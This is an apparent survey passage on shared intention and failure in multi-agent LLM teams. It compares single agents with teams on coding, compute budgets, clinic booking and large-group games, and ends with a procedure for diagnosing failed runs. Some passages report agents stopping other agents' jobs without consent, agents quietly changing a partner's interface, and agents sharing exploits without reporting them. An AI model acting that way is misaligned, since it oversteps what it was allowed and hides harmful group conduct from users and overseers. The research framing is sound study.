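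Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system also did not reliably close the gap. It should have helped if the teams had lacked only a common goal. But eight agents that share the goal of a safe system still have to settle which of them will test it, and simple team reasoning gives them no way to choose between eight equally good answers. Naming a lead settles the question and, on the SharedPlans account, gives the testing step an owner.

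The lead can test and repair the program alone, so the remedy may work mainly by putting one agent in charge of the whole again. It therefore doesn't show that the team with a lead has pooled its agency. Under STEAM, any agent that saw the program fail would instead have told the others.

A duty to report to one's teammates gives outsiders little protection if the team is doing something harmful. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an attack in which agents used exploits that other agents had shared on a message board. It presents no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the group.

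### One agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The users all drew on something scarce:

- Researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers shared a queue for merging code before a deadline.
- Urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic.
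- Friends or colleagues shared a food order or a booking.

The table gives results for teams whose agents could send messages. The budget and queue figures are percentages of the best possible value. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without the clinic losing track of the patient they displaced.

| Shared resource | Model | One agent for all users | One agent per user |
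|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| **Merge queue** | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| **Clinic calendar** | Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

These agents had no common goal, so their lack of a shared intention isn't a fault. The comparison shows how this can leave their users worse off. The comparison also reflects a difference in knowledge, because a single agent sees everyone's request, while each team member initially sees only one.

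In the computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, and told it to rank the jobs by value. Teams of four and eight with a lead did better than the single agent.

The merge queue results suggest that the lead helped partly by ranking the changes. Teams merged the more valuable of two changes first in only 19% to 49% of cases, compared with 97% to 100% for the single agent. Once the Opus 5 agents all knew the release manager's priorities, they did about as well without a lead as with one. Team reasoning requires an objective for the group, and these agents had been given only their users' objectives.

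Communication was mostly not the problem for Opus 5 teams in the clinic, although in half of the scenarios the facts that made a patient urgent arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where an Opus 5 team missed such a patient, some agent had all the facts by the end, and in 57% the agent handling the patient had them in time for its last action. That agent often booked a later day anyway to avoid moving a routine appointment. Teams that could read the shared patient notes but couldn't send messages did better than teams that could send messages.

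Three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 71% to 95%, well above the single agent's 84%. The instructions were to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and finish the booking before ending the call. Two of these concern only how an agent treats its own patient. The instruction about other callers made more difference for Sonnet 5, whose teams reached 92% with it and 83% when a different instruction replaced it.

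In the group orders, one user made an explicit request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order was nearly always sent this request (in 94% to 99% of runs), but had it in context when ordering in only 47% to 67%. The order honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time if the agent had seen it, and 19% to 36% if it hadn't. When the researchers reran orders that Opus 5 teams had got wrong, 46% came out right by chance, compared with 73% when software blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages. Letting only one lead agent check out made almost no difference.

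A group can get better results without its members acting together. In the computing-budget case, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs with this interference usually scored higher. Like Agent A quietly replacing B's interface, the interference may serve the group, but it fails Bratman's condition about the partner's intention.

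### Hundreds of agents

Much larger groups may have no messages, names or plan. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three small models write strategies for games with up to 256 players. They told a model either to be selfish or to serve the group, and the model then turned its strategy into a program. During the game, each program received only the number of players who had cooperated in earlier rounds.

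In one game, a player can keep a point or put it into a fund that doubles and is then shared equally. A contributor gets back half a point in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. In another game, everyone gets 2 points if at least half the players contribute, and those who don't contribute keep an extra point. With 64 players, the best outcome is for exactly 32 to contribute, which gives a total of 64 × 2 + 32 = 160, compared with 128 if everyone contributes. Programs meant to serve the group contributed too often because they had no way to coordinate on who should contribute, so groups did best when only about half their members used such programs.

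Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of more successful users. The results below are from the end of the simulation, on a scale from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributing to a common fund** | 65% | 4% |
| **Reaching a threshold of contributors** | 57% | 23% |
| **Harvesting a renewable resource** | 91% | 15% |

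In groups of 64, selfish instructions came to dominate all three games. These players do not act jointly under any of the accounts based on reasoning, intentions or commitments. Their losses come from a conflict between the users' interests rather than from weak skill, since a selfish program that takes as much as it can is doing what its user asked. Better programs might even make the losses worse.

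Large groups can also coordinate without a plan. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) repeatedly paired copies of one model and rewarded both copies if they chose the same word from two options. Most groups settled on a single word. For one pair of words, copies of Llama 3.1 initially favoured one, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. These groups acquired a convention that their members would not have chosen alone, although no copy proposed it and each was rewarded only for matching its current partner.

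### Shared agency or individual skill

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 paper by Mert Cemri and colleagues, sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking the result. A failure's group shows where it appears, but not always what caused it. If no agent tests a program, for example, the agents may not know how, or each may expect another to do it.

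*CooperBench* examined the causes of 50 failed runs by pairs of coding agents. In 42% of them, an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner wouldn't carry it out. In 32%, an agent failed to keep a promise or made one that its partner couldn't check, and in the remaining 26%, the agents communicated badly. The largest group of failures violates Bratman's requirement that plans fit together, and the theory of joint commitment covers the broken promises.

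Newer agents seem to fail somewhat differently. Mediratta and colleagues found that pairs of Opus 4.8 agents usually discussed the right part of the code, and they reached a concrete agreement in 59% to 74% of conversations. The agents often tried to keep these agreements but failed. About a third of their messages went unread, and agents read fewer than a quarter before starting to edit. Tracing such failures by hand is slow. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, explain that a small error can spread through many rounds of interaction, making it hard to find which agent and step caused it.

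Three common failures can involve shared agency:

- **An unreported change.** Agent A switches from a list to a dictionary without telling B. A's own code may be perfect.
- **Duplicated work.** Both agents write the same function because neither knows who has taken it on.
- **No one checking.** Each agent could test the whole program, but none treats this as its job.

Such a failure may mean that the agents broke a shared plan, or that they needed one and never had it. But if A puts its code in the wrong file or can't write a working test, the problem is just A's weak individual skill.

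The simplest measurement compares a team with one agent. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, define collaboration gain as

Γ = (performance of the team) / (best performance of one agent with the same computing budget)

A Γ above 1 means that working as a team helps. For the contradictory pairs in Mediratta and colleagues' experiments, Γ was roughly 0.26 when the two agents were unaware of each other (they solved 16%, against the single agent's 62%, at a similar cost). When the second agent started from the first one's finished code, the agents solved 54%, and Γ rose to about 0.87. They did better because they worked one after the other, without forming a shared intention. So a high Γ shows that an arrangement works well, but it isn't evidence of joint action.

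Testing each agent's part separately gives a more direct answer. In 92% of the single agent's failures, its code did not do what the tests required, which is a failure of skill. When two agents worked in parallel on contradictory requests, 58% of the failures were cases where each half passed its own tests but no way of combining them passed. For complementary requests, 53% of the failures came from code that merged cleanly but used inconsistent names, function inputs or data formats, as with the list and the dictionary.

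Another way to rule out differences in skill is to keep the agents' inputs the same and change only how the agents are grouped. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) put a number in each agent's prompt. The nine agents in a group had either the same number or nine different ones, but both conditions used the same full set of prompts across all the groups. Gemini groups completed an average of 7.25 of eight jobs with different numbers and 5.50 with a common one. The agents asked for the most popular option almost equally often in both conditions, so the difference came from how their choices combined. The different numbers probably helped by giving identical agents a way to take different roles, which doesn't require them to think about the group.

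A developer could combine these methods to diagnose a failed run:

1. Give one agent the whole task and the team's total budget. If it fails too, the task may simply be too hard for the model.
2. Test each agent's part separately. If a part fails its own tests, the agent that wrote it lacked the skill or misunderstood its subtask.
3. If the parts pass but the whole fails, restart the run just before things went wrong and put the missing information in the context of the agent that needed it. If the team now succeeds, someone failed to send the information or to read it, and the message log will show which.
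4. If the team still fails, name one agent as responsible for the neglected step. If that solves the problem, the plan had left the step without an owner.

The developer should repeat each step many times, because language-model agents behave differently from run to run. If an agent has the skill, information and responsibility to act but still doesn't, the most likely explanation is that it doesn't keep its commitments.

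The evidence so far points mostly to the last two steps. Mediratta and colleagues tried something like the third by giving each agent its partner's request word for word and telling both to solve the two problems together. Success on contradictory pairs rose to 56%, close to the single agent's 62%. In most of these runs, the agents also agreed on who would write the contested code, and those runs succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the others. In 15% of the conversations, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew. This may be a sensible shared plan for two agents, but it would be a poor way to organize a hundred.

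On Bratman's account, a shared intention consists of linked states of individuals, so reading messages on time and keeping promises can be relevant to it even if they are also individual skills. The account requires more than working well alone, because an agent must also adjust to what its partners need. A developer can measure this even in teams that succeed, by forcing a change of plan halfway through a task and counting how often the agent that makes the change tells the others before they build on the old plan.
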